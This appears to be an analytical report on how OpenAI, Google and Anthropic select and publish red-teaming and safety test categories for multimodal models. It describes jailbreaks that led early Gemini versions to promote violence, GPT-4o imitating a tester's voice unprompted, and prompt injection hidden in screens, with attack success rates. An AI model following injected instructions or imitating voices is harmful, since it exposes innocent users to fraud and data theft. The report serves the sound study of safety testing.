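The questions show how OpenAI thinks about marginal risk. For the sciences, software, cybersecurity, weapons and AI research, testers should ask where the model "meaningfully" changes the risk through speed, accuracy, efficiency, cost or the expertise required. For violence and self-harm, they should ask only whether the model refuses. This difference may help explain why the GPT-4V card excluded weapons on marginal-risk grounds but kept disinformation, although OpenAI has not made that connection.

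### Four phases of testing

GPT-4o accepts any combination of text, audio, images and video, and can produce text, audio and images. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 people from outside OpenAI tested it between early March and late June 2024. They spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries. OpenAI divided the testing into four phases.

| Phase | Testers | What the model took in | What it produced | State of the model |
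|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio, text | Audio, text | Early versions, still in development |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Early safeguards |
| 3 | 65 | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Improved safeguards |
| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Audio | Final candidates, in the iPhone app |

The phases had 170 places in total, so many testers probably took part in more than one. Testers in the first phase could not use images. In the last phase, they had spoken conversations in the app, with video as an extra input. Every phase included audio, and OpenAI asked testers to concentrate on risks from speech when they explored the model and attacked its safeguards. It did not publish how many testers worked mainly on images.

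For Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, a reporter interviewed four people who had tested OpenAI's models. One, who asked for anonymity because of a non-disclosure agreement, had tried five or six versions of GPT-4o over three months, with specific functions to test in each. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4, had a much more open invitation to explore new uses. These two accounts illustrate the difference between open-ended and pre-set testing, but they can't establish that OpenAI's approach changed in general. One GPT-4 tester remembered the staff as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work." Most of the interviewees thought the company listened to them and fixed what they found.

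Outsiders were still testing GPT-4o when OpenAI released it in May with text output only. The company said it held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, staff compressed a separate set of tests, for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, into a single week before the launch. A member of the team that ran them said a week was enough but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed". The outside campaign lasted nearly four months, so it doesn't seem to have faced the same pressure.

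### The categories and the people

OpenAI lists the following categories for the outside testers:

- disallowed content, such as illegal erotic material, violence and self-harm
- misinformation and disinformation
- bias
- ungrounded inferences
- sensitive trait attribution, such as guessing someone's nationality from an accent
- private information
- geolocation
- person identification
- emotional perception and anthropomorphism, which means treating the model as if it were human
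- fraud and impersonation
- copyright
- natural science capabilities
- multilingual observations

The list is broader than the six areas for GPT-4V. Outside testers now covered geolocation and person identification, which OpenAI had previously measured itself. But the GPT-4o card includes no photo-based results for either, so readers can't tell whether the testers found nothing, found something minor, or spent little time looking.

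Medical advice is no longer a named category. Healthcare was among the testers' fields of expertise, and OpenAI itself ran 22 evaluations of medical knowledge. GPT-4o beat the previous model on 21 of them, scoring 89.4% on one set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, up from 78.2%. All 22 used text, so they don't show whether GPT-4o is better than GPT-4V at interpreting scans, which GPT-4V did inconsistently. OpenAI gave no reason for dropping the category. Perhaps it thought the warnings about GPT-4V were enough, or testing speech took up the available time.

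The testers reported expertise in 26 fields, the same 26, in the same order, that OpenAI listed in its September 2023 advertisement for its Red Teaming Network. This match suggests that OpenAI drew at least partly on a pool it had planned before the campaign, although the white paper describes choosing the areas first and then finding suitable people. OpenAI could still choose different people from that pool for each project. The list includes biometrics and linguistics, which are relevant to voices, but not audio or photography.

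### Speech and the imitated voice

OpenAI explains in the web version of the *GPT-4o System Card* that it concentrated on speech because the audio capabilities "present novel risks", while the work on text and images could build on GPT-4 and GPT-4V. This reason matches the first input in the white paper, and a finding from the campaign supports the choice.

OpenAI already knew from its work on Voice Engine, an earlier system for generating speech, that people might want to clone a voice. During testing, GPT-4o sometimes imitated a voice when nobody had asked it to. In a recording on the web page, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI called such cases rare but gave no rate. It linked some to very short, often inaudible messages, which users may send by accident when they cough or talk to the app in a noisy car.

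A fixed set of risky requests would be unlikely to reveal this fault, because no risky request caused it. The answer to OpenAI's question about who or what poses the risk was the model itself. Fraud is the obvious related harm, but Ahmad and colleagues also treat the imitation as a product fault, since the assistant should keep the voice it started with. OpenAI could fix that fault without first deciding how much harm an accidental imitation does.

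OpenAI trained the model on examples that used its approved voices. It also added a classifier that checks the output as the model generates it and stops the conversation if the voice changes. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false, and each false alarm could cut off a user who had done nothing wrong. OpenAI then tested the classifier on recordings from the red team and found that its performance varied more across languages.

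OpenAI changed older categories when it applied them to speech. For ungrounded inference, it separated traits that a voice can't reveal, such as intelligence, from traits it plausibly can, such as accent. The model was supposed to refuse to guess the first kind and answer cautiously about the second. The share of correct responses rose from 60% in an early version to 84% at release. The test was harder than the one on which GPT-4V scored 100%, because a model that refused everything would fail part of it.

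OpenAI tested speaker identification in a similar way. The released model correctly refused to identify people by their voices 98% of the time, up from 83% for an earlier version. It was also supposed to answer harmless requests, such as naming Abraham Lincoln when someone reads out "four score and seven years ago", but it complied with only 83% of these. The GPT-4V card had no comparable measure for photos of people.

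To test for disallowed content, OpenAI had a computer voice read its existing text tests aloud, much as it had turned text jailbreaks into screenshots for GPT-4V. The model refused about as reliably in speech as in text. However, the recordings were clean, and OpenAI acknowledged that they might not represent real conversations, with background noise or people talking over each other. It had anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards, so this easily repeated test was least informative about the conditions that seemed to cause trouble.

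Testers also got the model to repeat false claims and produce conspiracy theories aloud, and they worried that an emotional voice would make these more convincing than text. OpenAI ran a separate experiment on political persuasion with over 3,800 people. Audio clips in the model's voice shifted opinions 78% as much as clips made by humans, and conversations with it 65% as much as conversations with a person. These results are reassuring about how the model compares with human speakers, but they don't measure whether its voice is more convincing than text.

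### What OpenAI found about images

OpenAI addresses images in a footnote, where it says that it also evaluated text and vision and updated its safeguards, and that "no incremental risks were found" beyond those in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards. The statement comes with no scores for the image tests and no description of what they contained.

The same card describes GPT-4o as "especially better at vision and audio understanding" than existing models. Under the white paper's first input, better vision is a reason to examine image inputs more closely. OpenAI may have done so and found nothing new, but it did not publish enough for anyone else to check. "Incremental" also refers only to added risk, so GPT-4o could have kept every fault of GPT-4V and still posed no incremental risk.

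The scientists on the red team found signs of progress in GPT-4o, which could identify some protein families from an image of their structure and interpret contamination in bacterial growth. It still made frequent mistakes with complicated figures and often misread scientific terms and genetic sequences. The GPT-4V card had set weapons aside on the assumption that images added little. The GPT-4o results show that the model's ability to read images was changing, though they don't suggest that images had made it dangerous.

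The biological-threat evaluation could have tested that assumption. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. OpenAI describes this as a test of text capabilities and does not mention images. It did not publish a measurement of how much image input added to this risk for either release.

### Limits, and the missing rule

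The written procedure is useful because it makes developers consider who could be harmed before testing starts and gives outsiders a chance to correct the first list. The voice finding is good evidence for keeping some of the work exploratory, since OpenAI had planned for deliberate voice cloning, but testing also revealed accidental imitation.

Ahmad and colleagues describe several limits of red teaming. A campaign tests a model at one moment, and the model may change afterwards. It also takes a lot of time and money, which smaller developers may not have. Spending hours on hateful or violent material can harm testers psychologically, and publishing a new jailbreak can help attackers. Early access may also give some testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Another limit affects the choice of areas more directly. As models become more capable, fewer people know enough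 to judge their answers in advanced fields, so an area could look safe because nobody on the team could recognise a dangerous answer.

The procedure has no scoring rule or weights for its four inputs, which can easily conflict. For example, medical advice might be a very common use with little expected change in capability, while geolocation might be rare but change a lot. Two teams could therefore follow the paper carefully and reach different lists. The procedure also sets no threshold for dropping an area, such as how many clean results OpenAI needs before it can rely on an older model's assessment.

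OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks, set thresholds for releasing models, not for choosing which areas the red team should examine. Under it, OpenAI rated models on cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, and at the time could release only those that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. GPT-4o's text reached medium for persuasion because it outperformed human writing in three of twelve comparisons.

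OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure under a framework agreed by the G7 countries, comes a little closer to stating a rule. It says OpenAI rates risks by likelihood and potential impact, compares them with defined thresholds and uses "structured scorecards" to prioritize which to reduce. The report doesn't give the scales or thresholds for these general ratings, or explain whether the ratings affect which areas OpenAI red-teams. Its example of red teaming is the GPT-4o campaign, for which it repeats the numbers of testers, languages and countries.

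A formula could not cover every risk. Nobody could have scored the accidental voice imitation before discovering it, and OpenAI reasonably says that some risks need expert judgement. It is easier to set a rule for dropping a known area. A developer could run the same image tests on the old and new models, publish both results, and state in advance how large a difference would return the area to red teaming. Ahmad and colleagues themselves want "externally specified thresholds" alongside red teaming, which would take part of the decision away from the company.

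OpenAI has since described red teaming more narrowly. Discovering new risks was the first of four goals in the 2024 white paper. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes red teaming as stress-testing particular safeguards and supplying data for evaluations, and it puts subject experts' exploration of a model's abilities under a separate heading. The company's examples of such exploration concern biological threats. Imitating a coughing driver doesn't bypass any safeguard, so it is less clear which outside testers would now be responsible for finding that behavior.

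## Google's Gemini: categories drawn from content policies

OpenAI starts from four inputs, including what a new model can do better than the last one. Google relies more on a standing list of content that none of its models should produce. Its first technical report on the Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), explains how it applied that list to images. Google later revised the report to cover Gemini Advanced, the version of its chat assistant that ran on its most capable model, Ultra. Those models are obsolete, but Google still organises much of its safety reporting the same way.

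### Impact assessments, then policies

A team at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, begins by writing an impact assessment, which an internal safety council reviews. The team uses published research, outside expertise and its own work on ethics and safety. For Gemini, it considered the risks of text, image and video input, then designed evaluations for sexually explicit, violent and hateful answers, harm to children, and representational harm, which means portraying or serving some groups of people unfairly. It also considered how people might use the models for surveillance, especially by giving them pictures or video.

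Google takes most of its test categories from its safety policies, which it says "define the categories against which we measure launch readiness". The areas it names are child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, harassment, dangerous content such as instructions for making weapons, and malicious content. Other guidelines cover bias and the neutral treatment of disputed subjects. To create training examples, Google divided the policies into about 20 types of harm, including ungrounded medical advice.

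Google says its wider product policies are based on research and its "extensive experience with harm mitigation", but it doesn't give a separate reason for each area. Nearly everything on the list would also apply to a text-only chatbot, so image input seems to have changed how Google tested the categories more than which categories it chose.

### Who runs which test

Google's developers use the results of development evaluations to improve a model throughout training. A group outside the development team runs separate assurance evaluations to judge the model, usually at the end of a training run or another milestone. This group keeps its prompts separate and shares only general findings with the developers.

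Without this separation, a model could score well because its training had included the test prompts, which may explain GPT-4V's perfect score on ungrounded inferences. But Google's two sets of prompts follow the same policies, so a harm that no policy covers could easily be missing from both.

Google also had specialist internal teams red-team a December 2023 version of Ultra in two exercises. In adversary simulations, testers played attackers with a defined identity, goal and skill level. The least skilled attacker had no advanced coding or prompting ability and would spend several hours trying. Simple jailbreaks made early versions of the model promote violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. In structured red teaming, testers looked for policy violations that affected some demographic groups more than others, and compared mild attacks with strong ones. Even mild attacks exposed weaknesses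 across the policy areas. Google did not report separate results for images from either exercise.

For Gemini Advanced, 164 employees in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations. Tens of thousands of other staff tried the product informally and submitted about 100,000 in the first 14 hours.

The outside testers worked from a different list of risks: autonomous replication; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cybersecurity; and societal risks such as bias and factual errors. Google chose a small number of independent groups for their expertise in these areas. The areas included those in the White House's voluntary commitments from AI companies, a US executive order on AI, and the Bletchley Declaration, which countries signed at a 2023 summit on AI safety. Google advised each group on scope, but the groups designed their own tests and wrote their own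 reports. None of the areas is specific to images, and Google's own report includes none of the groups' findings.

### What Google tested with images

Google found during training that text-only safety examples were "ineffective" against harmful requests that combined text and images, so it had to create separate training data for those combinations. This is a strong reason to test every policy area again with images.

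For the content-safety test, experienced content moderators found images and wrote adversarial questions about them. Google preferred this to generating images artificially, because it thought artificial images might not reflect the variety of pictures that users upload. People graded the answers. The model ran without its usual safety filters, so the test measured the model's own behaviour. One possible weakness is that moderators may be less familiar with what people photograph when they want help, such as a pill bottle with a worn label, than with what people post on online platforms.

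The first results were poor enough for Google to begin dedicated safety work on images. It then saw "notable improvements" in the newest Pro and Ultra models. Google did not publish violation rates from before or after this work, the number of images, or a breakdown by policy area. In the text tests, medical advice and harassment needed particular improvement, but Google did not disclose whether the same was true for images.

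Google described its tests for representational harm more fully. In one, it compared the model's captions with human-written ones and found no large differences in quality between images of people with different skin tones or gender appearances. It acknowledged that the human captions could be biased. In another, it used photos from different parts of the world and found that the models worked less well on images from poorer regions and from outside North America and Europe. Testing only for policy violations would probably miss this problem, because a model that fails to recognise a stove in a poor household hasn't produced forbidden content.

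To test ungrounded inferences, Google asked questions that a photo usually can't answer, such as "What level of education does this person have?" It also included photos with relevant evidence, such as a person doing a job that requires a qualification. Human graders recorded whether the model refused and, if it answered, whether it relied on something visible. This design is better than counting refusals alone because it can also detect over-refusal.

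The published result is much less useful than the design. Google reported only that its models "can make ungrounded inferences" when prompted, with no consistent pattern of doing so more for one group than another. That covers fairness between groups, but a model that judged everyone's character from their face equally readily would still be harmful. OpenAI, by contrast, published a refusal rate for GPT-4V.

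Google's video tests suggest that these inferences can also lead to policy violations. The models did worst on hate and dangerous content, and Google traced some of those failures to invented details or ungrounded inferences. A developer that treats inaccurate descriptions as a quality problem and hateful answers as a safety problem could miss this connection.

### What the model cards report

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), a later technical report, follows a similar plan. Its safety section begins with Google's overall process, then covers policies, desired qualities in answers, training, development tests, assurance tests and outside testing. Automated red teaming has its own part. But Google releases models much more often than it writes such reports. Google DeepMind said in a model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), that it would publish a detailed report once per model family.

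Readers therefore depend on the cards for most releases. Fortune reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without safety documentation and then published a six-page card, which at least one AI governance expert called "meager". Google said any suggestion that it had broken its transparency commitments was "inaccurate" and promised to publish the fuller report later.

Google DeepMind's December 2025 *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* compares the model with Gemini 2.5 Flash on five automated measures.

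| Measure | Change from Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | −3.1% |
| Multilingual safety | +0.1%, "non-egregious" |
| Image-to-text safety | −2.3% |
| Tone of refusals | +3.8% |
| Unjustified refusals | −10.4% |

The image-to-text score measures compliance with Google's safety policies. A minus sign in the safety rows presumably means fewer violations, since Google describes the one increase as "non-egregious". If the last row measures what its name suggests, the model also became less likely to decline harmless requests, so it didn't improve its safety scores just by refusing more.

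The table gives only changes, so readers can't tell how often the model still broke policy. If −2.3% means percentage points, the share of answers that broke policy might have fallen from 3% to 0.7%, or from 30% to 27.7%. The figure also combines all the policy areas, so one area could have become worse while the others improved.

The change can also be too small to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an image-to-text change of −0.33% from Gemini 3 Pro. If a test had 1,000 prompts and about 5% of answers broke policy, chance alone would often move the rate by more than that.

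Frequent releases make long-term comparisons even harder. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a card from August, describes a model built on Gemini 3.6 Flash. That model had appeared only a month earlier and was built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). Measuring how image safety had changed over several such releases would require adding up the separate changes, and the total would be meaningful only if Google had kept the test the same.

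The Gemini 3 Flash table has no row for representational harm or ungrounded inferences, the two areas where Google's 2023 image tests were most distinctive. The table's image score also comes from automated grading instead of the human graders used in 2023. This makes the test much cheaper to repeat but possibly less accurate, since Röttger and colleagues had little success with automatic graders on image prompts. The table briefly describes each measure but gives no reason for choosing these five.

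Google comes closest to giving a reason in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the card for a model that makes and edits pictures. The card says that Google's evaluations and red teaming "align with" its AI principles and its generative AI policies, including its list of prohibited uses. This confirms where the categories come from but doesn't explain why only some policies get their own published score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promised more information than earlier cards, but the additions it mentions concern training data, distribution and intended uses.

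The newest models may not have a card available when people start using them. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Carbon's general release on November 10, 2026, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Neon on November 18. On November 23, Google DeepMind's official list, *Model cards*, included Gemini 4 Argon but neither of these later models, though the list may have been out of date.

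### Severe risks and the Frontier Safety Framework

Google uses a different method to choose its most serious risk categories. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, introduced in May 2024, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. To set them, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need. For example, an untrained person might need expert help in a laboratory to make a biological weapon, so the threshold would be the ability to provide that help.

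A content policy sets a standard for a model's answers, while the framework concerns the model's abilities. A model may have those abilities even if it refuses every question about weapons.

By November 2025 the framework covered four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cybersecurity; machine learning research and development; and harmful manipulation. It also included an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) briefly explains that the company chose these four domains because "early research" suggested that severe risk was most likely to arise there.

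Google has changed the list over time. The 2024 version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents. Google revised the framework again in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the new version better overall but objected that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". The same objection applies to the content policies, which Google also writes and can change.

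None of the four domains is specific to images. Under Google's method, image input should matter when it makes one of the harmful paths easier, for instance by letting a would-be weapon maker photograph a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. The first Gemini report contains no sign that Google tested this. Experts judged the model's answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Google scored answers to over 360 closed-ended questions on chemical hazards, but the report's description of these tests does not mention images.

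Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far more detailed, with separate threat models and sections on outside testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. No heading in its first 90 pages refers to images, although the tests under those headings could include them.

### The case for starting from policy

A written policy gives graders a definition of failure they can apply to successive models, and it makes frequent testing practical. In 2023 Google ran its policy tests on every trained version that went into a product, but tested for dangerous capabilities only when a version had greater or new abilities. Between February and early November 2026, Google published or updated 16 Gemini model cards, and it could hardly have run a four-month campaign like the one for GPT-4o each time.

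A standing list should also make it harder for a busy team to drop a category without explanation, as OpenAI did with medical advice for GPT-4o. Outsiders can't check whether Google does better, because it publishes a single image score instead of a score for each category. Consistency therefore mostly benefits Google's own staff.

Content policies tend to describe harms a company already knows about, often from older products, and this is the main argument against using them to choose what to test. In the first Gemini report, Google answers that policy tests are only one part of its work. Outside groups look for "blindspots", and Google uses less structured red teaming to find new vulnerabilities, for which it can then build automated tests. The impact assessment is another chance to notice risks the policies omit, and Google did look beyond forbidden content when it tested for ungrounded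 inferences.

This answer is reasonable, but it depends on new findings becoming regular tests. Surveillance is a difficult case because it doesn't fit neatly into any of the policy areas Google named. A street address, for example, is harmless unless someone wants it for stalking. Surveillance also isn't one of the framework's four severe-risk domains. Google's assessors recognised in 2023 that image and video input could help people watch or track others, yet the report contains no test of geolocation or person identification. Google didn't explain why the published tests left surveillance out. It may have tested for it privately, judged the marginal risk to be small, or had no policy defining what counted as a failure for its graders.

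## Anthropic's Claude: usage policy and specialist testers

Anthropic also takes its test categories from a written policy, its Usage Policy (formerly its Acceptable Use Policy). This policy covers what people may not do with Claude, while Google's list mainly describes content that its models should not produce. Surveillance fits more easily into a list of forbidden uses, because tracking down a stranger is something a person does with a model.

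Forbidden uses are harder to test for than forbidden content, because a stalker and a delivery driver could send the same photo of a house with the same question. To find out whether a model can tell them apart, a tester has to invent a purpose for the user and reveal it over a conversation.

### The first image tests

The Claude 3 family, released in March 2024, was the first from Anthropic to accept images. The *Claude 3 Model Card* reports that the company's Trust and Safety team checked the models against its use policy by holding multi-turn conversations with them, using images and text. The card gives child safety, dangerous weapons and technology, hate speech, violent extremism, fraud and illegal substances as examples of the topics covered.

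The team gave each response two grades, one for whether it was harmless and one for whether it was desirable, meaning that the model had described the image accurately and given a thorough, informative answer. The second grade therefore also detected over-refusal.

Claude 3 Opus, the largest model, responded harmlessly to 370 of 378 prompts (97.9%), and the mid-sized Sonnet to 375 (99.2%). This is weak evidence that Sonnet was safer. If the two models were equally likely to fail, and the failures were independent, 11 failures would split at least this unevenly about 23% of the time. Anthropic didn't break the results down by topic. If the team had spread its prompts evenly over a dozen topics, each would have had about 31, and a perfect score on 31 prompts would be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

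The card describes two faults that the team found but gives no overall score for desirability. The models sometimes misidentified what was in an image. They also sometimes failed to notice or acknowledge that an image was harmful, especially when the accompanying text looked innocent. Anthropic used such cases to improve Claude 3 and other models. Palaskar and colleagues later measured a problem with image-text combinations that resembles the second fault.

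Anthropic tested for discrimination with written descriptions, such as a kidney patient whose age, gender and race varied, and used a multiple-choice test for stereotypes. The card describes no similar tests with photos of people, although OpenAI had made stereotyping from photos one of its six areas for GPT-4V. The card's account of the tests for biological, cyber and autonomy risks doesn't mention images either.

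### How Anthropic explains its choice of areas

In June 2024, Anthropic described the kinds of red teaming it had tried in its post on the challenges of the practice.

| Kind of testing | Who or what attacks | Areas |
|---|---|---|
| Policy vulnerability testing | Outside specialists, working with Anthropic | Topics in the Usage Policy, such as child safety |
| Frontier threats | National security specialists | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; autonomous AI |
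| Multilingual and multicultural | People who know the language and region | Local topics, as in a four-language project with Singapore |
| Automated | Another AI model | Behaviour that Anthropic wants to reduce |
| Multimodal | Trust and Safety staff and outside testers | Image and text risks |
| Open-ended | Crowdworkers and members of the public | Whatever the testers choose |

Anthropic uses the term "policy vulnerability testing" for in-depth testing by people who know a subject in its usage policy well. The company worked with Thorn on child safety, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on election integrity, and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism on radicalisation. Anthropic says it involves such groups because threats that could badly harm people or society call for sophisticated methods and outside expertise. According to Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to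 be standardized* (2024), the company thinks open-ended public testing offers much more breadth than depth.

Anthropic tested image inputs because they were new. It calls red teaming before release critical, particularly for models with new capabilities or new kinds of input, and says that image input could bring new risks "(e.g., fraudulent activity, threats to child safety, violent extremism, etc.)". According to AIwire (2024), Anthropic also saw image tests as a way to exercise the whole system. A deployed assistant combines the model with classifiers that look for harmful requests and extra instructions that make the model more cautious. An image could get past one of these safeguards even if the model itself would have refused.

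These reasons explain why Anthropic tested images and why it wanted specialists for the most serious topics, but not why it named fraud and extremism as image risks and left out medical advice and guesses about people's character. Anthropic hasn't explained that choice, but most likely the team responsible for preventing misuse ran the exercise and started from the misuse it already dealt with.

The post also doesn't make clear how much specialist knowledge went into the image tests. It mentions outside testers for Claude 3's image input without naming them, and it doesn't say whether Thorn or the other policy groups worked with images. Anthropic had begun turning specialists' findings into large automated tests by then, but only for national security and elections.

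### Naming people in photos

During the Claude 4 period, Anthropic wrote in its developer documentation that users "cannot" have Claude name the people in a picture, and that the model will refuse such requests. The rule makes no exception for celebrities.

Because the rule is so broad, testers have several things to check. They can show the model photos of well-known and unknown people and count refusals, much as OpenAI did for GPT-4V. They also need to check that Claude still describes the scene, including details such as the colour of someone's coat, when it declines to name a person. They can use longer conversations to test whether added context makes Claude less likely to refuse. They should count every name Claude gives, whether correct or not.

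The word "cannot" makes it unclear what a pass would mean. *Contextual identity laundering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the documentation doesn't clearly distinguish between a model that lacks an ability and one that declines to use it. Rephrasing a request won't help an attacker if Claude can't recognise faces, but if it can, only its refusal prevents it from identifying someone, so a developer should measure both the ability and the refusal. The post also found that the model's explanations varied from one turn to the next.

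The same post says that the Usage Policy bans facial recognition in two places, and that those bans are aimed mainly at law enforcement and other institutions. If so, the rule that protects people from being identified by a curious individual is on a product page rather than in the policy from which Anthropic draws its tests, and a team working through the policy could miss it. Anthropic may well test the rule anyway, perhaps under privacy. But the detailed contents of its September 2026 system card have no heading for person identification, so outsiders can't see how well Claude follows the rule.

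### Images in the later system cards

Anthropic's cards have grown much longer since Claude 3, but images have become less visible in them as a safety subject. The 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes safety evaluations that Anthropic runs on fully trained models, and classifiers that continuously monitor prompts and answers for harmful use. The abstract of Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 lists tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, agentic safety (the safety of models that take actions for a user) and alignment. Images could be relevant to any of these tests, but none is specifically about images.

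The most informative recent card is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1. It covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos, which has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic tested single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages.

| Setting | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
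|---|---|---|
| Developer interface, no added instructions | 94.67% | 0% |
| Claude.ai, with Anthropic's standing instructions | 99.53% | 0.34% |

Several subjects from the 2024 image exercise reappear in this part of the card, including child safety, illegal substances and violent extremism. "Multimodal" is now a heading only in the chapter on capabilities, which covers tasks such as operating a computer. The harmful-request results have no separate figure for images, and it is unclear from the card whether any of the requests included an image. The 378 prompts were meant partly to set a baseline for judging models over time, but none of these results can be compared with it.

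Anthropic may have mixed images into the 16 areas, tested them separately without publishing the results, or stopped testing most of them. In the longer conversations, another Claude model plays a user whose aims and tactics Anthropic's policy experts have described. Claude produces only text, so these conversations probably contain no photos unless Anthropic supplied them separately. The new model did worse in them than its predecessor on tracking and surveillance when it had no standing instructions, and a request in that area could easily start with a photo.

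Combined scores can hide a problem specific to images. Suppose 5% of requests included an image, and the model's failure rate on those rose from 2% to 12%. The overall score would fall by half a percentage point, which is less than the 0.73-point margin of error Anthropic gives for Fable 5.1. Anthropic separates its results by policy area, which allowed it to trace most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Claude Opus 5 to illegal substances. It could also separate results for images by marking which prompts contain one.

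Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in vision and highlights safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the new card under headings that follow its numbering, with safeguards in section 4 and agentic safety in section 5, as before. None of the review's headings concerns image safety, but Mowshowitz writes mainly about what is new, so the review could have omitted a routine image test.

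### Instructions hidden on a screen

Prompt injection has become a much more prominent image-related risk. When Claude operates a computer, it receives pictures of the screen and decides where to click and what to type. Some of the emails, web pages and documents it sees come from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such material, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's.

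Unlike in the 2024 exercise, where the user was trying to misuse Claude, the user here has done nothing wrong and may be the victim, for example if the hidden text tells the model to forward private messages. An attacker also has more to gain from a more capable agent, because it has access to more accounts and can do more with them. Anthropic has kept improving Claude's computer use, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists this among the model's gains.

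The Fable 5.1 card has separate sections on prompt injection for coding, computer use and web browsing. In October, Anthropic (2026) published results for newer models on its Transparency Hub. The prompt injection figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. The benchmark records whether an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The models ran without the extra protections that Anthropic adds to its products.

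| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% |

Attackers' success against Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, fast model, varied widely by setting, which its overall figure doesn't show. They succeeded in 0.2% of coding cases, 4.0% of cases in which the model used software tools, and 24.4% of cases in which it worked through a screen. Reading instructions from pictures may be part of the reason, but desktop tasks may also be longer or give an attacker more places to hide text. Anthropic doesn't separate these explanations. Testing the same hidden instruction once as plain text and once in a screenshot would help to do so.

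Attacks succeeded much less often in another test. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on earlier Claude models and ran it 200 times on each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios. Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 worked against Haiku 5.5. The difference is partly because the benchmark allows 15 tries. If those tries were independent, a 24.4% success rate would mean that about 1.8% of single attempts worked. That is still at least 18 times the rate in Gray Swan's test, so the scenarios and attacks must also differ in ways that affect the success rate. A developer that ran only Gray Swan's test would have had little reason to worry about attacks through screens.

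The second row of the table covers deliberate misuse. Anthropic gave each model control of a computer in a closed test environment and asked it to carry out 112 harmful tasks. These involved surveillance and collecting people's data without permission, producing and spreading harmful content, or large-scale abuse. Opus 5.5 resisted hidden instructions far better than Haiku 5.5 but refused slightly fewer of these tasks. Developers need a separate category for each risk because resisting hidden instructions and refusing a user's harmful requests are evidently different skills.

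Anthropic says it does this testing because models now take actions as well as answer questions. The published tests cover screen images because agents use screens. Readers can learn little from them about how models handle a photo of a stranger uploaded to a chat.

### What specialists catch

Some harmful answers sound sensible to people outside the field. The policy experts who reviewed self-harm conversations for the Fable 5.1 card considered it an improvement that the model suggested certain substitutes for self-injury less often. Many lay graders would probably have marked such suggestions as kind and practical, but clinicians dispute them, and research hasn't shown that the substitutes meaningfully reduce self-harm. Specialists can also judge marginal risk. When the model gave too much detail about how abusers groom children, Anthropic concluded that protective literature already contained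 as much, a judgment that requires knowing that literature.

The method depends on the specialists' access to the model as well as their knowledge. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that deeper access let the two government institutes' red teams find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. This access included prototypes of safeguards, which Anthropic gave them before launch.

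Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that most of its red teaming was done in English and from a US perspective. The 2026 tests use seven languages, which is an improvement, but translating a request doesn't give testers local knowledge of images. A gesture or flag that is harmless in one country may be a threat in another, and a tester who doesn't recognise it won't think to photograph it.

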